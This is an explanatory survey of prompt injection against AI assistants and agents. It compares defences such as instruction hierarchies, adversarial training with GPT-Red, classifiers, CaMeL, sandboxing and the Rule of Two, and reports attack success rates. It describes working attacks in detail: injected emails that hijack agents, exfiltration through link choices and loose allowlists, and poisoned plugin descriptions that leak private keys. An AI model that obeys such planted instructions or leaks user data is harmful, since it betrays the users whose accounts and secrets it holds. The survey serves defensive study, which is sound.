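A record of little harm is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 billion. The average cost is $100 million a year, but the chance of no such attack in three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. After three years without one, a company that looked only at its losses would probably conclude that the risk was close to zero. One working injection could cause a loss this large because millions of people use the same few assistants, so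 an attack that works on one user may work on many.

The argument that the risk is manageable is convincing for the recent past, at least for crude attacks and for thefts that people would notice. It does not justify giving assistants more freedom, because in that period many of them could do little or had to ask first. If an assistant never lost an email while it needed approval for each message, that is little evidence that one sending messages by itself would be safe. Rehberger is right about this even if no disaster ever comes.

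Companies could measure some of this instead of guessing. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique fake secrets, such as passwords, between July and November 2026. Any attempt to use one would show where it had leaked. He found that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. Those leaks did not come from prompt injection, but a company could plant similar secrets in the mailboxes its assistants read to detect some thefts that no employee had noticed.

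## Can models and filters learn to ignore injected instructions?

Models already ignore most of the crude injections on public web pages. To help them resist skilled attackers, developers train models to rank instructions by source, mark outside text so models can recognize it, and add separate classifiers that look for injections. In the most thorough published test, none of these methods stopped attackers who had time to adapt.

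### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks who may tell the model what to do. OpenAI's hierarchy puts system and developer instructions above the user's, and a web page or email should never divert the assistant from the user's request.

This rule is hard to apply because users often want the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. If a user asks for help with a list of tasks from her manager, the assistant should do what the list says. The model has to judge how much authority the user has given the text, and an attacker can exploit any mistake.

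The training methods StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to separate instructions from data. Each training example has an instruction and a separate block of data that contains an attack, and the model learns to follow the instruction and ignore the attack. Meta SecAlign also trains the model to prefer the correct answer over one that obeys the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of both methods created the attacks in advance, using fixed rules and automated searches.

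In a newer approach, the attacks come from a second model that learns to attack while the first learns to resist. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes such an attacker. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. An invented example shows how this works:

- **The user's task:** summarize today's unread email.
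- **What GPT-Red controls:** the body of one email.
- **What counts as a successful attack:** the assistant forwards a tax document to an outside address.

GPT-Red writes the email, and the assistant then works on the summary. GPT-Red gets a reward if the assistant forwards the document, and the assistant gets a reward if it ignores the attack and finishes the summary. If it didn't have to finish the summary, the assistant could earn its reward by refusing to read email at all. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the models' normal abilities or make them refuse legitimate requests.

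As the assistants improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. An early version of GPT-Red found that inserting text written to look like the model's own reasoning worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time. The same attack works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red. Training can therefore greatly reduce a known weakness, such as the one Ye and colleagues studied.

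### Marking and filtering outside text

Spotlighting puts special markers in the input to separate trusted instructions from outside text, and the system prompt explains what the markers mean. In one version, the software inserts an unusual character between the words of a web page, so the model can recognize even a short passage as outside text. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

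Both methods are cheap because they require no retraining. But the markers, like role tags, are only more text in the model's input.

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can scan a web page before the assistant reads it, or the assistant's output before it takes effect. Developers typically train it on a mix of harmless text and known attacks, and they can add it to an existing product without changing the main model. OpenAI uses systems of this kind to scan for injections and block them.

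Because injections are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 emails and web pages, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless texts will catch nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

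Other detectors look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked the model. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, the returned text probably caused it, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

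### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Three used prompting, three used training, four were classifiers, and two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on secret checks. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, dealt mainly with jailbreaks. The 14 researchers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies with little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

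The team chose the attack it considered most likely to beat each defence. Most were automated attacks that kept revising their text in response to the defended system's behavior. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and, according to Willison, a $20,000 prize fund. The table shows the results for the ten defences that address prompt injection, taken from a chart that Willison reproduced:

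| Defence | Type | Attack success rate with fixed or weak attacks | Attack success rate with automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% |
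| Model Armor | Classifier | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% |

The researchers mostly used each defence's own benchmark, so the rows are not a ranking. Some figures in the study's text also differ from the chart. For example, the text gives success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. For MELON, it gives 76% for an attacker who did not know about the defence and 95% for one who knew exactly how it worked, so MELON did not fail only because the attacker knew about it.

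The human participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The researchers also compared the participants with one of the automated methods on a subset of scenarios. The automated method succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

Classifiers failed partly because many successful injections did not look malicious. Some, like the EchoLeak email, read like ordinary office notes about company policy. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but text that looks like a routine note can get past both.

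The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of it. Their program also received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt, which would help it far more than a pass or fail result. The competition is better evidence about real attackers because the participants succeeded with limited information.

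Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that experiments can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that a determined attempt to break it failed.

### Automated attackers and continuous testing

Developers now use adaptive attacks to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built for its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how Atlas's agent would respond. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises and retests the injection several times before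 choosing a final version. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

In one attack it found, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's CEO a letter of resignation instead. Other attacks directed the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its tests by people or in outside reports.

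When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. OpenAI may also change the agent's safety instructions or the monitoring around it. After one such discovery, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent in December 2025. Attacks on Atlas could still succeed after that, as Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration showed in August 2026.

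GPT-Red, which followed in July 2026, attacks many kinds of assistant, not just a browser. In a copy of an earlier public competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, people did better than the program. The two tests used different programs, models and scenarios, so they don't show whether people or programs are better attackers in general.

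OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it.

Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google, to protect its Workspace office applications, collects known attacks from its own human testers, automated tests, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and add it to a catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variations. Google uses some to train its classifiers and keeps others to test them. It also uses such data to train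 Gemini to ignore injections.

Google measures the effect of a new defence by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without it. This comparison is sound, but a test set made of variations on known attacks can't show how well the defence handles an unrelated one. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences trained on fixed collections of attacks. Google's automated tests may discover some unrelated attacks first, as OpenAI's attacker did.

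### What do the latest system cards report?

The most recent detailed figures are for models released between July and September 2026. The table also includes an older Claude model to show the effect of repeated attempts with safeguards on.

| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | One (average per attempt) | Not stated | 0.21% |
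| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan: general injection test | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Opus 5 figures are from The Decoder, and the Opus 4.6 figure is from VentureBeat. These figures do not show whether Claude or GPT is safer. Even the Gray Swan rows may not be comparable, because OpenAI used a particular set of 1,810 attacks from early 2026, and the versions and settings of the two tests may differ.

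Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. The attack success rate on OpenAI's indirect injections fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the Gray Swan test it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Both are large improvements, but the first is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI used the GPT-Red method both to train Astra and to generate the test attacks. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts only about 3% of the time. The 8.5% rate on the Gray Swan test, which is an outside test, shows that its attacks were harder for Astra to resist.

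Failure rates also depend on where the injected text comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content. The rate for these indirect attacks is more useful for choosing a browser assistant.

OpenAI gives no separate injection rate for browser use. The closest result comes from a browsing task in which the agent found a simulated message board with instructions to, for example, disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in normal use.

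Writing for Google, Gavish reports that training made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions and made attacks succeed less often, but gives no rate to show how large the improvement was.

The safeguards around a model do not remove the danger of repeated injection attempts. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A single rate for the model would hide this difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since September, including the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the table is slightly out of date.

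### Is a lower success rate enough?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and expects that it will never be fully "solved". It argues that finding and fixing weaknesses faster than outsiders can exploit them makes attacks harder and more expensive, which reduces the harm to users. Banks and email providers similarly filter fraud and spam without expecting to stop all of it. A filter that stops 95% of a fixed set of attacks cuts the number that succeed by a factor of 20.

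Willison argues that this is not good enough for a security boundary, a barrier meant to keep attackers out. In his view, even blocking 99% of attacks is "a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will keep searching for the remaining 1%. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 14 has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Willison also worries that describing several imperfect protections as "defense in depth" gives people a false sense of security. PYMNTS likewise describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's browser tests as a meaningful risk.

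Attacking pays when a success is worth more than c/p dollars, where c is the cost of an attempt in dollars and p is the probability that it succeeds. If each attempt costs $1 and 5% succeed, a mailbox has to be worth more than $20 to the thief. If only 0.2% succeed, it has to be worth more than $500. That would discourage a thief who expects to make $50 from an ordinary mailbox, but not one who wants merger details worth $1 million.

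If attempts are nearly free, fewer attackers will give up. At a tenth of a cent per email, the two thresholds are 2 cents and 50 cents, so the thief who expects $50 would continue. Users would still benefit, because the same number of emails would produce one twenty-fifth as many victims. OpenAI's claim about reducing harm is therefore stronger than its claim about discouraging attackers. The published success rates don't include the cost of an attack, and criminals could lower that cost by building automated attackers like GPT-Red.

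A large provider can also watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. Willison welcomed OpenAI's plan to do this, since it should leave attackers little time to reuse a working method. It would not protect the first victims, and a spy who wants only one particular mailbox may need the method only once.

The falling success rates are a good reason to prefer a newer model and keep its filters on, but not to give it all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Willison is right about assistants with that much access, because a single successful attempt can expose everything the assistant can read.

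## Can sandboxing stop private data from leaving?

Sandboxing limits what a program can read, do and contact, so that a hijacked one can do little damage. Sandboxing an AI assistant assumes that an injected instruction will eventually fool the model. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, quote OWASP's latest top ten, which urges developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* states this as a rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A developer can check a design against this rule without guessing what an attacker will write.

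A sandbox can prevent data theft by removing any part of the lethal trifecta. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to remove.

### Closing the outgoing channels

The simplest measure is to stop the chat window from loading images from other servers. The user loses some pictures, but image addresses can no longer carry data out, no matter what the model writes. Many products instead allow a list of approved destinations, and a single bad entry can defeat the list. Willison describes three examples:

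- **Salesforce's AgentForce (2025).** The list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered it and received data about sales leads.
- **Superhuman (January 2026).** The email program approved docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data that arrives in a web address, so the attacker needed only a form of his own.
- **Google's Antigravity (2025).** This coding tool's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests it receives.

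In all three cases, the assistant contacted only approved destinations. Developers therefore need to check whether an outsider could read data sent to a destination, even one owned by a reputable company. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address is not enough. A very strict list of approved sites also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

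### How a careful address rule failed

Anthropic blocked Claude's web-fetching tool from opening addresses that Claude had written itself, which could carry private data, but allowed it to open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used such links to make Claude spell out the user's name.

This design had impressed Willison (2026) before Paul found a flaw in it. Paul claimed on his page that AI assistants had to identify their users letter by letter because of an anti-abuse measure. The page showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. The private data came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so the attack did not need access to a mailbox.

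Every address passed the check because the private data was encoded in Claude's choice of links, not in the addresses. Choosing one of N links can reveal up to log₂ N bits, so k choices can reveal up to k × log₂ N bits. With 26 links, each choice can reveal up to about 4.7 bits, and eight choices are enough to spell an eight-letter name.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. It fixed the problem by stopping Claude from following links in fetched pages, which closes this route but makes the tool less useful for research. In principle, an attacker could still learn something from which search results Claude opens, but would first have to get suitable pages into those results.

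OpenAI lets ChatGPT open a web address automatically only if the address is already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses it finds on the open web, and the address ChatGPT opens must exactly match one of these. An address with the user's private data attached will not normally match, so ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. When a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

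An attacker could still publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to record them all, and use them as Paul used his links. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. The attacker then couldn't reuse a page for a repeated letter, but could publish a separate page for each letter in each position, which would take 260 pages for names of up to ten letters. Rehberger acknowledges that a limited leak would remain. He also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the rule and fail to apply it in new features.

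### One model plans, another reads

Address rules are hard to apply to an assistant that has to email people and browse widely. Another approach is to keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model can use tools but receives only the user's request, while the quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools.

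Ordinary software passes information between the two models. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "email-summary-1" and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then tell the software to display the summary without reading it. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the quarantined model send anything.

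*Design Patterns* describes six arrangements of this kind:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing about the choice of action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | The contents of those calls |
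| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, another reads | The text stored under a name |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Not its target: it limits injections in the user's own prompt |

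For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. With map-reduce, a malicious file in a search for invoices can at worst be miscounted as an invoice.

The paper applies the patterns to ten applications, from an email assistant to a product recommender. The patterns all work by restricting what the agent can do. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

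### Bob's document in CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 to close a gap in the dual-LLM pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with a request to email Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can plan the task without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them. If the notes contain an injection, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will send the document there.

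CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and email it.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The program can require a particular format, so the address has to be an email address and not a paragraph of instructions.
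4. The interpreter records that both details came from the notes. It fetches the document and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The notes may contain text from outsiders, so the policy allows the email only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the document isn't sent unless the user approves the email. An injection could also keep Bob's address but swap the document's name for a confidential file's. A policy can block this if the file's tag excludes Bob as a reader, but if Bob is allowed to read the file, he may receive it instead of the intended document.

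This is information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can be used based on that source. Separating the two models can also improve privacy. The quarantined model does the easier job, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer. The company running the privileged model would then never see the notes or the document.

### What does CaMeL cost?

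CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but later tests show that it can greatly reduce the number of tasks a model completes. When nobody was attacking, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of users' tasks in *AutoDojo* without a defence but only 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the success rates of two sets of attacks from 50.4% and 34.7% to 0.3% each. The results varied by model. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini completed 66.7% of the tasks, while GPT-4o-mini still let through 6.4% of one set of attacks.

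Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any tool output, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out how to read it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of CaMeL in multi-agent systems, reports that the researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool description to make CaMeL reasonably useful. They consider this a modest job that developers need to do only once per set of tools.

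Better documentation won't help if the steps themselves are in outside text. For example, a user may ask the assistant to do the tasks her manager has emailed her. A model that never reads the email can't plan those tasks, but allowing the email to change the plan would also let injected instructions change it, which CaMeL prevents.

An agent that works by looking at a screen has a similar problem at almost every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might be on the screen. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, though it improved the performance of some smaller models.

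The planner's isolation did not prevent what Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". An agent's plan typically includes closing any cookie notice, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent's click opens the attacker's site, even though the agent has followed its plan exactly. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click is only a position on the screen, whereas an email has a recipient that a policy can check. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out and instead tested visual checks, which they expected to be fallible.

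### Isolating plugins from each other

In the 2023 ChatGPT attack, text from a browsing plugin made ChatGPT read email through Zapier's plugin. The attack worked because both plugins' descriptions and results were in the same conversation. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each plugin in a separate process with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses a plugin and passes it the data it needs, with the user's permission.

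If an email plugin needs a file from a cloud-drive plugin, it must request that function from the hub. The hub returns the required format for requests and responses, and relays the messages only with the user's consent. Ordinary software handles this exchange, so an injection can't make it skip a step. The hub also compares each request with a plan it made from the user's original query. If the user asked only for a summary of her email, the permission window would warn her that a request for cloud files was unexpected.

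The hub can automatically check that a date or a number has the right form, but free text can hide an injection, so the user may have to review it. IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop attacks within a single plugin. A malicious email can still take over the plugin that reads it, and that plugin may have all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself. However, IsolateGPT asks the user before irreversible actions such as sending email. The isolation added less than 30% to the running time of about three quarters of the test queries.

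### The Framing Gap

*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, compares some of these designs with defences that rely on the model. Rahman and Kim gave an agent a fake secret, a rule that the secret could go only to one trusted server, and a web page to summarize. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing left the computer. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the page with an injection but not after reading a clean version.

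GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of plainly worded attack. The researchers then wrote eight versions that made the leak look like a routine part of the task. Some presented the secret as a checksum or a required field, and others gave the attacker's server a name similar to the trusted server's. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 51 of 160 trials (31.9%). Another run of the same test gave 40.0%, and success rates for individual versions ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 31.9% figure applies only to this set of wordings.

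Removing the confidentiality rule raised the leak rate only to 38.1%, so the rule had done little to prevent leaks. A stricter rule against sending the secret "in any form" reduced the rate to 0%. When the researchers dropped that phrase and kept only a list of specific forbidden actions, the rate rose to 48.8%.

They tested the main defences on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leak rate under reworded attacks |
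|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the web page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | 32.5% |
| Closed list of destinations | 0% |
| Planner-reader split | 0% |

These are single runs with a lot of random variation, so they don't show that SecAlign made the agent less safe. In a separate check, SecAlign stopped a standard injection of the kind it was trained on.

The 0% rates follow from the designs, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. A list that permits only the trusted server blocks every other destination by definition. In the split, the planner holds the secret but never sees the page, and the reader that processes the page can't leak the secret because it never receives it. The planner could still leak the secret by mistake, and the paper gives two different counts of such leaks, none and one in 100. With the split, the agent produced a usable summary of nine out of ten clean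 pages, but summarizing is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains.

Rahman and Kim also tried a guard that searched outgoing data for the secret. On GPT-4o, the secret got past it every time when written backwards. An improved guard could undo reversal and several other encodings, but it always missed ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. A closed destination list doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't inspect the data.

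The study does not show that finished products leak at these rates. ChatGPT resisted all 48 valid attempts with some of the same attacks, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Each test also allowed the agent only one action, so the tests did not cover an attacker who splits a secret across several requests.

### Limits on what a browser agent can reach

Google has built a version of the destination list into Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for each task, sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type. For example, an agent ordering the ingredients for a recipe needs to read the recipe site and act on the supermarket's. The user's mailbox is in neither set, so an injection in a recipe comment can't make the agent open it.

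A component that never sees web content decides which sites belong to the task. Chrome also limits the web addresses the model generates to known public ones. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so injected text can't reach it directly. The critic may still misjudge the action. Parker gives no attack success rates.

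The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker's full design hides embedded pages from unrelated sites, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read an embedded page from another site.

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, tested a browser extension that considers the type of request as well as the site. If the user only wants a summary, the extension blocks requests that would change or delete something, even on an approved site. Combined with two layers that look for injections, this check reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 0.67%. The prototype's guard intercepts two common functions that web pages use to send requests. Images and ordinary page visits can send data without those functions, so they would need separate controls.

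**Logged-out browsing** limits the private data an agent can reach but leaves the outgoing channel open. If the agent's browser isn't signed in to anything, an injection that tells it to open the user's mailbox only gets it to a login page. This works well for comparing products or reading the news, but the agent can't manage the user's orders or email. It can still leak what the user has told it or what it remembers. Logging Claude out of every website would not have stopped Paul's attack, because the user's name was in Claude's memory.

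**A separate browser profile** is a compromise. It keeps its own cookies and logins, so the user can create one for the agent and sign in only to the supermarket. A hijacked agent could still misuse the supermarket account, including any saved address or card, but it would not be signed in to the user's email. The user loses this protection by signing in to email in that profile, for example to get a login code.

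### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The third property is broader than the outgoing channel in the lethal trifecta because it also covers actions such as deleting files and buying products.

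Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer can make it comply in three ways:

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant would work |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads email only from trusted senders |
| Private data | It works in a test environment with no real data |
| Changes and outside contact | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

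None of these gives a user everything she might want from an email assistant. The first also depends on senders keeping their accounts secure, since a criminal who takes over a friend's account becomes a trusted sender.

An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of properties to another. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before opening the user's files. Any injection it picked up on the web could still distort its work, but could not make the agent send the files out. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent less severe harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answers.

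If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves the agent's actions. The protection then depends on whether that person reads the approval requests.

### Do users read what they approve?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loss of attention as "approval fatigue".

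The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. A shopper may also check a payment more carefully than a programmer checks a command. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. In late October 2026, Anthropic said this mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

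Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 injection attempts for Anthropic against each of three recent Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without this safeguard, so most of the protection in this test came from the models. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger started from a request to summarize a web page and got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different attacks and possibly different settings.

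Confirmation requests may work better when they are fewer and concern decisions that users understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they are poor rather than dangerous, but this at least suggests that they read them. Chrome's agent asks before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment, or sends a message. A useful request would show the exact recipient and the data about to leave, because users can't make an informed decision if they are asked only whether to continue.

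### When the task needs a new destination

Sandboxing offers the least protection when a task requires sending private data to someone the assistant has never contacted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find three plumbers online and request quotes. A list of trusted recipients will not include the plumbers, because the assistant gets their addresses from web pages, and one of those pages may belong to a criminal.

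A CaMeL-style system can still limit the damage by controlling which data goes into the message. If the message contains only the user's name, address and description of the leaking pipe, a fake plumber learns no more than a real one would. An injection on his page can't add the contents of the mailbox, because the plan doesn't include opening it. Rahman and Kim recommend the same approach for open destinations, with software that marks private data when the assistant first reads it and then blocks any unauthorized output derived from it, even if the model has encoded the data.

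The user risks exposing more private data if she also asks the assistant to attach the relevant emails from her landlord. The plan then has to include opening her mailbox and sending part of it to a stranger. A reading model has to select the relevant emails, and an injection in any email it reads could make it select the wrong ones. The software can restrict the selection to messages from the landlord's address, but it can't determine which of those a plumber needs to see. The user would have to check the recipient and the attachments herself before the assistant sends them.

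## How can plugin stores and connection standards limit bad plugins?

A plugin's author can be the attacker, or an attacker can take over an honest author's plugin. Sandbox designers often assume instead that plugins are honest and only deliver hostile text written by someone else. A malicious plugin has an advantage over a malicious web page because the user has already approved it and its description enters the model's context before the assistant fetches anything.

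### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, the description that tells the model how to use a plugin also contains instructions that serve an attacker. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents, introduced the term in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and described two experiments with the AI coding tool Cursor.

In the first experiment, the plugin was a calculator that added two numbers and accepted a free-text note. Its description contained instructions to fill the note with the contents of two files on the user's computer, including a private key for logging in to other computers. Cursor followed these instructions, so the plugin received the key. Cursor had first asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window did not show the key, even when expanded.

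In the second experiment, Cursor also had a trusted plugin for sending email. The calculator's description contained a false rule that all email had to go to the attacker's address. Cursor sent the user's email there, although the user had named a different recipient. This attack, which Invariant calls "shadowing", works even if the assistant never calls the calculator, so a log may show only calls to the trusted email plugin.

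A malicious plugin can also start with a harmless description and change it after the user has approved the plugin. Security researchers call this a "rug pull".

Models have trouble rejecting poisoned descriptions because honest descriptions also contain instructions, which a model must follow to use the plugin properly. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* reports results from MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable of the 20 agents, which used OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to do worse because they followed instructions better.

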